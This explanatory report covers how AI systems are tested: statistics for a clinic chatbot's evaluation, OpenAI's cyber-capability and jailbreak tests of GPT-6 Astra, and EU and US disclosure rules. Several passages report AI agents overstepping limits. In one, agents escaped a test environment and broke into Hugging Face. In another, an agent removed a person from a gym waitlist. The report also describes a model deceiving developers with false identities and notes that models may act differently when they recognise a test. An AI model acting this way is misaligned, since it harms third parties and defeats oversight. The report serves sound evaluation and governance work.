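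The footnote refers readers to the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, where the figure appears without a derivation in a guest essay by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. Ten thousand prompts would produce one such failure on average, which may be where the number came from. A reader who relied on the figure would be far too confident after a run with no failures. However, the correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that simply running more prompts is hopeless against rare failures.

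His alternative is to simulate many kinds of user and unusual situation, as his firm did for Changi Airport's chatbot. This should find rare failures with far fewer prompts. But the testers choose prompts to provoke failures, so the share that fail does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. The clinic needs some prompts for finding failures and others for measuring how common they are, and it should report the two results separately.

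### When the scorer makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the scorer is always right. Suppose the clinic had used a language model to grade all 400 replies, to save the pharmacist's time, and the model had marked 16 (4%) as failures.

The true failure rate depends on two properties of the scorer. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and specificity is the share of good replies that it correctly passes. The failures it reports are a mixture of real ones it caught and good replies it wrongly marked down:

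observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranged, this becomes

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the scorer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the true failure rate is 2.6%. In that case, it caught eight of about ten real failures and wrongly marked down eight good replies. If its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 99.5%, the true rate is 5.9%, and it caught 14 of about 24 real failures and wrongly marked down two good replies.

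The same reported score of 96% could come from a chatbot that is right 97.4% of the time, which is above the clinic's pass mark, or from one that is right 94.1% of the time, which is below it. Asking more questions would not settle which, because the scorer would keep making the same mistakes.

The pharmacist can check the scorer by marking a sample of replies without seeing the scorer's marks. Most replies are good, so specificity is easy to estimate this way, but sensitivity is much harder. If the sample contains only ten real failures and the scorer catches eight, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%. The pharmacist could instead write 100 wrong answers and count how many the scorer catches, though invented mistakes may be easier to spot than the chatbot's own.

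Finding no failures is also weaker evidence if the scorer misses some. If it detects only 80% of wrong doses and finds none in 300 replies, the upper bound on the rate of wrong doses rises from 1% to about 1.2%. This is another reason to have a pharmacist read those replies.

### Asking again

The clinic asked each question once, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If it gets a particular dose right nine times out of ten, it will probably pass a single try. Asking five times would give the clinic about a 41% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

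A test that asks each question once can count answers as right that the chatbot gets right only some of the time. Suppose a chatbot always gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and gets each of the other ten right half the time. On a single try, it would score about 95%. If testers asked each question five times, it would probably get only 90 right every time. The clinic's 96% is also a single-try score, so it could include unreliable answers too.

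IMDA recommends repeating tests and looking at the lowest and highest scores as well as the average. A team that doesn't have the resources to repeat everything can run the full set once and then repeat a smaller group, such as the questions that produced borderline replies. But repeats don't count as new questions, so asking the 300 dosage questions five times doesn't justify putting 1,500 into the formula and claiming a bound of 0.2%. If the chatbot is always wrong about a medicine that isn't in the test, asking about the others again won't reveal it.

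### Reading the failures

A good overall score can hide a bad result on one topic, so IMDA wants teams to break results down and read the individual failures. Of the clinic's 16 failures, 12 were wrong answers about appointments and opening hours. The other four were dosage questions that the chatbot declined to answer even though the leaflet had the answer. The chatbot therefore got nearly 99% of the dosage questions right but only 88% of the other 100.

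The 96% depends on the mix of questions in the test. Three quarters of them were about doses, but patients may ask mostly about appointments. If only a quarter of patients' questions were about doses, the chatbot would be right about 91% of the time, well below the pass mark. Including so many dosage questions was sensible, but it raised the overall score. The clinic should report separate scores for the two kinds of question, or weight the scores by how often patients ask each kind.

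Next, the clinic can look for the faulty part by comparing what the search component fetched for each of the 12 wrong answers with what it should have fetched. If the search component fetched an old timetable, the fault is in retrieval or in the clinic's own documents. If it fetched the right one and the model misread it, better searching won't help. IMDA suggests that testers measuring retrieval first check whether it finds everything relevant, since models are usually good at ignoring some irrelevant text.

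The clinic can look up the scores the input filter gave the four declined questions. If the scores were just over the cut-off, a small change might be enough. If an innocent question scored far above it, the filter needs better examples or needs to be replaced. The clinic could also remove the filter in a test copy and see what changes.

Changi General Hospital's tester, Softserve, took a similar approach to an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. Besides checking the final summary, it compared the facts the model had extracted with a correct list. It then applied the medical guideline's decision tree to those facts to see what recommendation should follow. The AI Verify Foundation says ordinary code could do both checks, so the hospital relied less on a language model's judgement. The extra work is most worthwhile when mistakes would have serious consequences.

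A very low score may come from a fault in the test, such as a scorer that misgrades answers, so IMDA advises starting with a small run and reading the results before paying for a large one.

After any repair, the clinic has to run the whole test again. It should also keep some questions hidden from its software firm and use them for the final test. If the firm adjusts the chatbot until it passes the same 400 questions, the final score will mostly show that the firm knows those questions.

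### What changes when the application can act

The clinic might also let its chatbot book and cancel appointments. A patient asks for Tuesday morning, the chatbot replies that the appointment is booked, and the timetable shows the booking. A test that checked only the reply would record a success, even if the chatbot had cancelled another patient's appointment to make room.

In a similar incident reported by AsiaOne, an AI agent exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. IMDA's chief executive mentioned the case in October 2026 when he launched the agency's kit for testing agents, which extends the January Starter Kit. Companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, were consulted on the new kit.

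According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), testers using the kit check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and what decisions it made along the way. They also look for mistaken or unauthorised actions, and check whether the agent kept within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. The pilot's testers had already found it useful to look inside an application, and testing an agent properly seems to require it.

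For the clinic, each test case becomes a task instead of a question. Each task needs a copy of the timetable filled with invented patients, a written list of what the agent may do, and a log of everything it does. Some of the scoring gets easier, since a simple rule is enough to find cancellations in the log that nobody requested. A person has to judge other parts, such as whether the agent should have asked the patient before choosing a different doctor.

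Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, an agent will complete a ten-step task only about 90% of the time. This estimate is rough because real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but it shows why good results on single steps are not enough.

Testing can also do damage. According to Chee, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete an assigned task. The clinic's test copy should have no working connection to real appointments, patients' email addresses or payments.

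## Evaluating a general-purpose model

The clinic could predict most of what patients would ask its chatbot, but the underlying model's developer can't predict requests as well because the same model may also write software, mark essays or keep a shop's accounts. Customers add their own instructions, documents and tools, and a few will want help with a crime. Even if the model answered every dosage question correctly, the developer would know almost nothing about whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers.

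Developers of the most capable models therefore also run "dangerous capability evaluations", which test whether a model can do a particular harmful thing at all. The clinic worries about the chatbot's worst replies because it needs right answers nearly every time, but the model developer has to worry about the model's best ones because an attacker may need only one method that works. A tester who explains the task badly or stops too soon will make the model look safer than it is, and a developer that wants to release it has little commercial reason to try harder.

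McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that many leading companies have promised to run such tests. Some laws now require developers to publish the policies that contain these promises. Developers usually name a dangerous capability, set a threshold, draw out the model's best performance, compare it with the threshold, and test the safeguards before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of how it tested and protected that model, covers every step. Its claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability is easy to follow from start to finish.

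### Naming the danger and setting a threshold

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model can reach a High or Critical level of capability.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in many well-protected and important real systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so that is left to judgment.

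For biology, OpenAI uses test scores as "indicative" thresholds. One test has 322 questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI set the threshold at about 31%, the score needed to reach the top fifth of 36 human experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. A numerical threshold is easier to check than a word like "many", but it is useful only if the test measures something close to the danger. A model that can diagnose a written laboratory problem may still be unable to guide a novice through the work.

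When a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI must have stronger safeguards, even while the model is still inside the company. Unlike failing the clinic's pass mark, crossing the threshold does not automatically stop the release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not yet rule out the Critical level for Astra. That was a sensible point to tighten security, since waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under the old controls.

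### Drawing out the model's best performance

Testers give the model good instructions, suitable tools, plenty of computing time and several attempts, a step they call elicitation. OpenAI regards its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

The cybersecurity tests show that the time allowed can change the result. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used web browser. The model had the browser's source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas. The model produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure.

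The UK AI Security Institute has found the same problem more widely. In a research summary in *Updates on AISI's work*, it reports that raising the usual limits on computing power changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. Two scores are therefore hard to compare if one tester used ten times as much computing power as the other.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of completing an attack has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. One success may be enough to cause concern, provided the attacker can tell which try worked and can tolerate the failed ones.

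Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses a question about weapons may be able to answer it. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. Those figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasions. If OpenAI had excluded those 16 instead, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%.

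OpenAI's adjustment is deliberately cautious and probably overstates the model's knowledge. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a new model that refuses more often can get a higher adjusted score without having learned anything. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some of its biology scores to this. Testing a version trained to answer everything avoids the problem, though that version may differ from the released model in other ways.

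McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers who report only tests run with safeguards on. Such a result applies to the product on the day of the test, but readers may learn little from it about what happens once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

### Comparing the evidence with the threshold

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The benchmark is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty code, a description and the fix, and has to build a working attack.

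OpenAI treated the score with caution because the flaws were old enough that they, or attacks on them, may have been in the model's training data, a problem testers call contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to break in. Recalling a published flaw is poor evidence that a model meets the Critical threshold, which concerns flaws that nobody has reported.

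OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the system card, reports that the company built a new version of the test from 20 more recent serious flaws, all disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives its score as 39%.

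Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The new flaws may be harder. The original score also counts the best of five attempts, so if the new figure is an average, part of the gap would come from the difference in scoring. But the 39% is more relevant to the claim, because the model could not have memorised the answers.

The browser test is more relevant still, because it required unknown flaws in real software. But the experts found that the first attack had worked only against a build that lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked the model to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, the model took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

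*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's card, neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence is strong that the model can break into some well-protected systems, but the claim that it can break into many is based on only a few targets. OpenAI would lose time and annoy some customers if it wrongly rated the model Critical, but a rating that was too low could leave a dangerous model poorly protected. A Critical rating also advertises the model's ability, so a company may not always be reluctant to give one.

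### Testing the safeguards and deciding on release

Once OpenAI accepted the rating, it had to show that the safeguards could contain the danger. It considered two ways harm might happen: a criminal might use the model, or the model might do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

To test resistance to criminal use, OpenAI used "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because attackers had designed the prompts in OpenAI's standard jailbreak set to defeat earlier models. To check whether the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of that set from an attacking program that was not used in training.

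A 91.5% refusal rate would be weak protection on its own. Someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that can block dangerous replies, and it can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying.

OpenAI tested these layers together. Old jailbreaks no longer produced a working attack on ExploitBench, and four outside red-teaming firms found no new jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added defences against them. The search had an advantage over the outside firms because it could use the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. This makes the firms' result weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

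Part of a model's protection comes from restricting who can use which settings. With the default settings, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved security professionals, it completed 92%. Reporting either figure without the setting would badly mislead readers.

OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened these protections. Its Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They released the model on 3 September, with its most advanced cybersecurity uses initially limited to a small group of testers. Their standard was that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders can read many of the test results, but they can't tell from that standard which result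 would have stopped the launch.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as drivers do when they see a police car, or perform below its real ability. Its test results may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. Its written reasoning sometimes contains remarks about grading or monitoring, which are a useful warning sign, but their absence proves little because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer. Testers can make the test look more like ordinary use, but they can't be sure that they have succeeded.

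A model's awareness that it is being evaluated matters most in tests of what it chooses to do. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its results on whether GPT-6 Astra respects boundaries. One of those tests followed the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. It gave the model very hard tasks and a tempting but forbidden shortcut through nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

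The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking from a different test. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a language model simulated the whole environment, and GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, it created false identities to deceive software developers. Both results can be correct because the situations differed, and neither shows that the new model is more or less likely to break rules in general.

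### One model, three scores

Testers can get different results even when they agree on the model and the questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed bodies, found this in its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks in mathematics, reading and knowledge of different languages.

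The mathematics questions were word problems for schoolchildren with definite answers. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American team got 96.4% with the same eight examples.

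The teams shared their code and read the model's replies together. They traced the differences to the limit on reply length and to how the software picked out the final answer. For example, a model that is cut off before it finishes reasoning may never state its answer, even if it was solving the problem correctly. After these problems were fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%. The model itself had not changed. A reader who saw only Singapore's first score would have thought the model made almost three times as many mistakes as the American team found.

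The reading test exposed a disagreement that debugging could not resolve. It included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would invent answers. The scores below combine precision and completeness.

| Team | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

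The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions. None of the scores is necessarily wrong. The British figure may be closer to what a casual user gets, and the American one is closer to what the model can do with help. For a dangerous capability, it would be safer to rely on the higher score.

Only the American team ran the language test. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the examples of reasoning were in English, which may have made the gap look wider than it was. The network suggested writing examples in each language with help from native speakers.

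A further exercise in July 2025 covered AI agents and risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Teams find it harder to agree when they test agents, because each must also choose tools, a time limit and a simulated environment. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared practices.

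### Breaking into a simulated company

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that both models completed the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network on which models attempt a complete attack. It describes the network as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The result needs several caveats, but no model had completed even the institute's earlier, weakly defended network until April that year.

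GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute accurately says that the two newer models succeeded on "every completed run", but readers should still learn why one run was incomplete, because a tester who could quietly discard runs could discard the failures.

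The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right choice for measuring ability, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

Nobody was defending the network either. In a real company, security staff might notice the intrusion and shut it down. According to an earlier account from the AI Security Institute, its ranges had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model could therefore act very conspicuously without reducing its chance of success.

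Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) prominently notes that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better. But it leaves some doubt about whether the newer models would have succeeded every time from the intended starting point.

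The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute gives a median cost of $168.

The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. That seems reasonable, particularly for the part of the threshold about carrying out a complete attack given only a broad goal. The result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, because the network had no defenders, who are one of the main obstacles an attacker faces.

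### What a reader needs to know

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, is the most detailed published standard for reporting such tests. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks but consider it easy to extend to cybersecurity. It covers the danger, the test questions and scoring, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with people or another reference, and the interpretation. Canada's guidance for evaluators, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, starts with the test's purpose and the uses it should inform.

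STREAM also calls for reporting the exact version of the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on the UK institute's earlier network, gives results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older in three of ten. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, so readers need to know the number of runs as well as the version.

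The table applies a minimum list, drawn mainly from STREAM, to OpenAI's browser test.

| Detail | What OpenAI reports about the browser test |
|---|---|
| The danger, and what result would confirm it | Unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems; no number |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | GPT-6 Astra; no exact version or safeguard settings |
| The task, and whether the model could have seen the answer | A real browser, name withheld; the flaws were previously unknown |
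| Tools, time and human help | Source code, web access, up to 64 helpers; 29 hours, then 12; no expert hints |
| How testers judged success | Experts checked the attack and had the model repeat it on the official release |
| Number of attempts, including failures | Not given |
| A comparison with people or an older model | Not given |
| Conclusion, and what would have changed it | Meets the Critical threshold; no result that would have led to a different rating |

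OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the browser's name while the flaws may still be unfixed, and McCaslin and colleagues would let an independent body confirm such details privately. Its omission of the number of attempts is harder to justify. One success shows that the model can break into the browser, but an attacker who succeeds on the first try is a much bigger problem than one who needs fifty tries of 41 hours each.

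## Deciding what to publish and what to share in confidence

OpenAI did not publicly name the browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into, but the browser's maker needs to know about the flaws to fix them. Developers face similar choices about training data, filters and test results. They can publish this information or share it only with customers, governments or auditors, and each audience can use it differently.

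### Four audiences

The public needs to know what a system is for, where it fails and whom to contact when something goes wrong. Few of the invented clinic's patients would read a hundred pages about the model behind its chatbot, but journalists, researchers and patient groups might, and they could warn the patients. People whose writing or personal data may have gone into the model need enough information to assert their rights. The public can stop using a product, complain or sue, but can seldom check whether what they read is true.

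Customers who build on a model need more technical detail. The clinic's software firm has to know the model's exact version, its known weaknesses, which languages the safety tests covered and when the developer plans to change the model. With that information, the firm can add a filter, warn the clinic or choose another model. The firm has little power to demand more, because it is a small customer of a very large company.

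Governments need evidence about harm that could affect people who never chose to use the product, including harm from models that a developer uses only in-house. They can collect the same facts from every developer, compel answers and order changes. But if a government left a report unread, outsiders would not know.

Auditors need the raw material, such as failed test runs and the records behind a decision to launch. They usually can't order a developer to fix anything, but they can review this confidential material and publish their conclusions for the public to use.

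### Four things a developer might withhold

Developers withhold information mainly because it may contain trade secrets, help attackers or let someone cheat on a test. How good these reasons are depends on the information.

A list of training data could give away a trade secret, because a rival could copy a good choice and mix of sources. The EU requires a public summary of training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a compromise. Developers must name large public datasets, which rivals can find anyway. They may give little detail about licensed data, because the copyright holders signed the licences and already know. They don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. For material copied from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small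 companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains.

A developer that copied material from a million websites would list 100,000 of them, and a photographer with a small site would probably not find that site on the list. The Commission recommends that developers tell such people on request whether they used material from a particular site, but answering is voluntary. The compromise therefore protects developers from their rivals better than it serves the photographer. A search page that gave a yes or no for one domain at a time would help, provided the developer limited searches so that a rival couldn't reconstruct the list.

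Publishing a filter's design could help attackers. Suppose the clinic's filter blocks any message that scores above 0.8 for drug misuse. Someone with a copy of the classifier could use it to reword a request until it scored 0.79, and the clinic would never see the failed attempts. Inside knowledge also seems to have helped OpenAI's automated search find jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra that the outside firms had missed. That is a reason to share design details with auditors but not with the public. The clinic can still safely publish what the filter is meant to stop, how often it succeeds and how often it blocks innocent questions.

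Publishing a held-out test set, the questions that the clinic keeps hidden from its software firm, would defeat its purpose. The clinic can publish the number of questions, the topics, the marking rules and a few examples that it will not use again. It can also publish a "hash" of the file, a short code calculated from its contents by a standard program. Changing even one question would change the code. An auditor who later received the file could recalculate the code to confirm that the clinic had not swapped in easier questions after seeing the results, but this would not show whether the questions were any good.

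A developer can measure how much of a test appears in its training data and publish the percentage without publishing the test or the data, so fear of cheating is a poor reason not to report contamination. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed what 13 companies disclose and found that none adequately reported this overlap.

Developers usually have the weakest case for secrecy when an evaluation fails, because avoiding embarrassment doesn't justify secrecy the way protecting a trade secret can. If the failure exposes a flaw that attackers could use, the developer has a good reason to fix it before publishing the details, but affected customers may need a warning at once.

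Leaving failures out also makes the published successes misleading. Suppose a chatbot is right 93% of the time and the pass mark is 95%. It has about a 7% chance of passing a test of 400 questions by luck. If the firm ran five such tests with new questions each time and published only the best score, it would have about a 30% chance of publishing a pass. Readers therefore need to know how many tests the firm ran, even if it keeps the questions secret.

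### When a summary or a redaction is enough

A summary is enough when the reader needs only the conclusion and someone else can check how the developer reached it. For example, a patient needs only the software firm's count of declined requests for help misusing medicines, provided an auditor can see the requests and replies.

Developers can also give the same fact to different audiences with different precision. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can get the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to two significant figures. Customers get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion, which is probably all they need and reveals less.

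Other choices in the form are harder to defend. For example, only the authorities can see the description of how a developer looked for bias in its training data, although a firm building a hiring tool on the model would clearly find it useful.

A redaction works when the document still makes sense without the missing passage. The developer should also say what kind of information is missing and why. The clinic's software firm might write, "We have removed the filter's cut-off scores because they would help people get around it." Removing the results of a safety test would be much harder to justify, since most readers are looking for them.

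### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act specifies what information each of these audiences receives. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the Act's main provision on general-purpose models, developers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give other information to companies that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The only document they must publish under Article 53 is a summary of their training data.

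Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their developers must still publish the summary. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), available in the online AI policy archive AGORA, signatories promise to give customers the parts of the documentation meant for them and to answer justified requests for more within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The Code's form has no field for evaluation results, so the clinic's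 software firm would be wise to ask for them.

The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* argues that this neglects everyone except policymakers, and it calls for public reports. That criticism seems right for intended uses and known limits, which the public can use, but less so for the exact number of parameters.

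These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish a training-data summary. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers, which include demanding documents, getting access to models and requiring developers to reduce risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel where companies can report the developer of a model they build on.

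### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover far fewer developers than the EU's rules do, but require those developers to publish more about severe risks. The two laws share much of their wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York cut its maximum fines and changed its definition of a large developer to match California's.

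Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Californian law, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a short report with each new model. The report, which can be a system card, must cover details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. These larger developers' reports must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

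"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose in separate conversations would fall outside the definition, so its developer could comply with either law without publishing anything about doses.

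Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Outsiders cannot use public-records laws to obtain these summaries or reports of critical safety incidents. An amendment to SB 53 removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Lawmakers justified the secrecy by saying that the information could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but a developer could safely publish the date of each assessment and its overall conclusion.

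The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a statement with the state naming their main owners and contacts. A state office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The office can also consider requiring developers to report or publish more, so New York may be able to fill some gaps without a new law.

| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
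|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; fewer duties for open-source models without systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What the developer publishes | Training-data summary | Basic report on each new model; large developers add a risk framework and summaries of risk assessments and results | As in California |
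| What goes to the authority | Technical documentation, on request | Safety incidents; from large developers, summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus large developers' owners and contacts |
| What customers receive | Documentation for building on the model | Only what is public | Only what is public |
| What the developer may leave out or redact | From the summary: exact data mix, most details of licensed and private data, less-used domains | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | As in California |
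| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large developer that operates in the EU and the two states publishes its main data sources because of EU rules, and its results on catastrophic risk because of the states' rules.

In California and New York, a developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full version for five years. The developer decides what to remove, and neither state requires it to submit the full version. The retained copy is therefore useful mainly if someone later investigates.

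### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 the federal government tried a different approach, with an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. That June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

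In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose information about the arrangement. Some secrecy is reasonable, because officials can use early access to prepare for new cyberattacks even if the public never sees the results, and publishing their test questions would let developers train their models to answer them.

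By contrast, an attacker would learn little from the framework's terms, such as which models it covers, what officials may ask for and what happens if they find a problem. Without the terms, someone who hears that the government saw a model before release can't tell whether officials tested it for a month or hardly looked at it. They also can't tell whether the developer was free to refuse, which makes it hard to judge whether "voluntary" is the right word.

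### The arguments over compulsory disclosure

Voluntary disclosure is uneven, and a company can withdraw it at any time. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies are most secretive. Compulsory disclosure requires a candid developer's rivals to reveal their weaknesses too. The law can also penalize false claims. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

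One objection is that writing and updating these documents takes time, and a small company has fewer people to do it. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by asking less of small companies. SB 53 is "very light-touch", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and a company with $500 million in revenue can surely afford to summarise tests it has already run. But the exemptions may leave customers of smaller developers with less information.

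Box-ticking is a more serious problem. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for the summaries that the EU requires and had found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models. Enforcement had not yet begun, so the result is better evidence of what an unenforced duty achieves than of what companies will do under enforcement. Even now, the AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used particular works.

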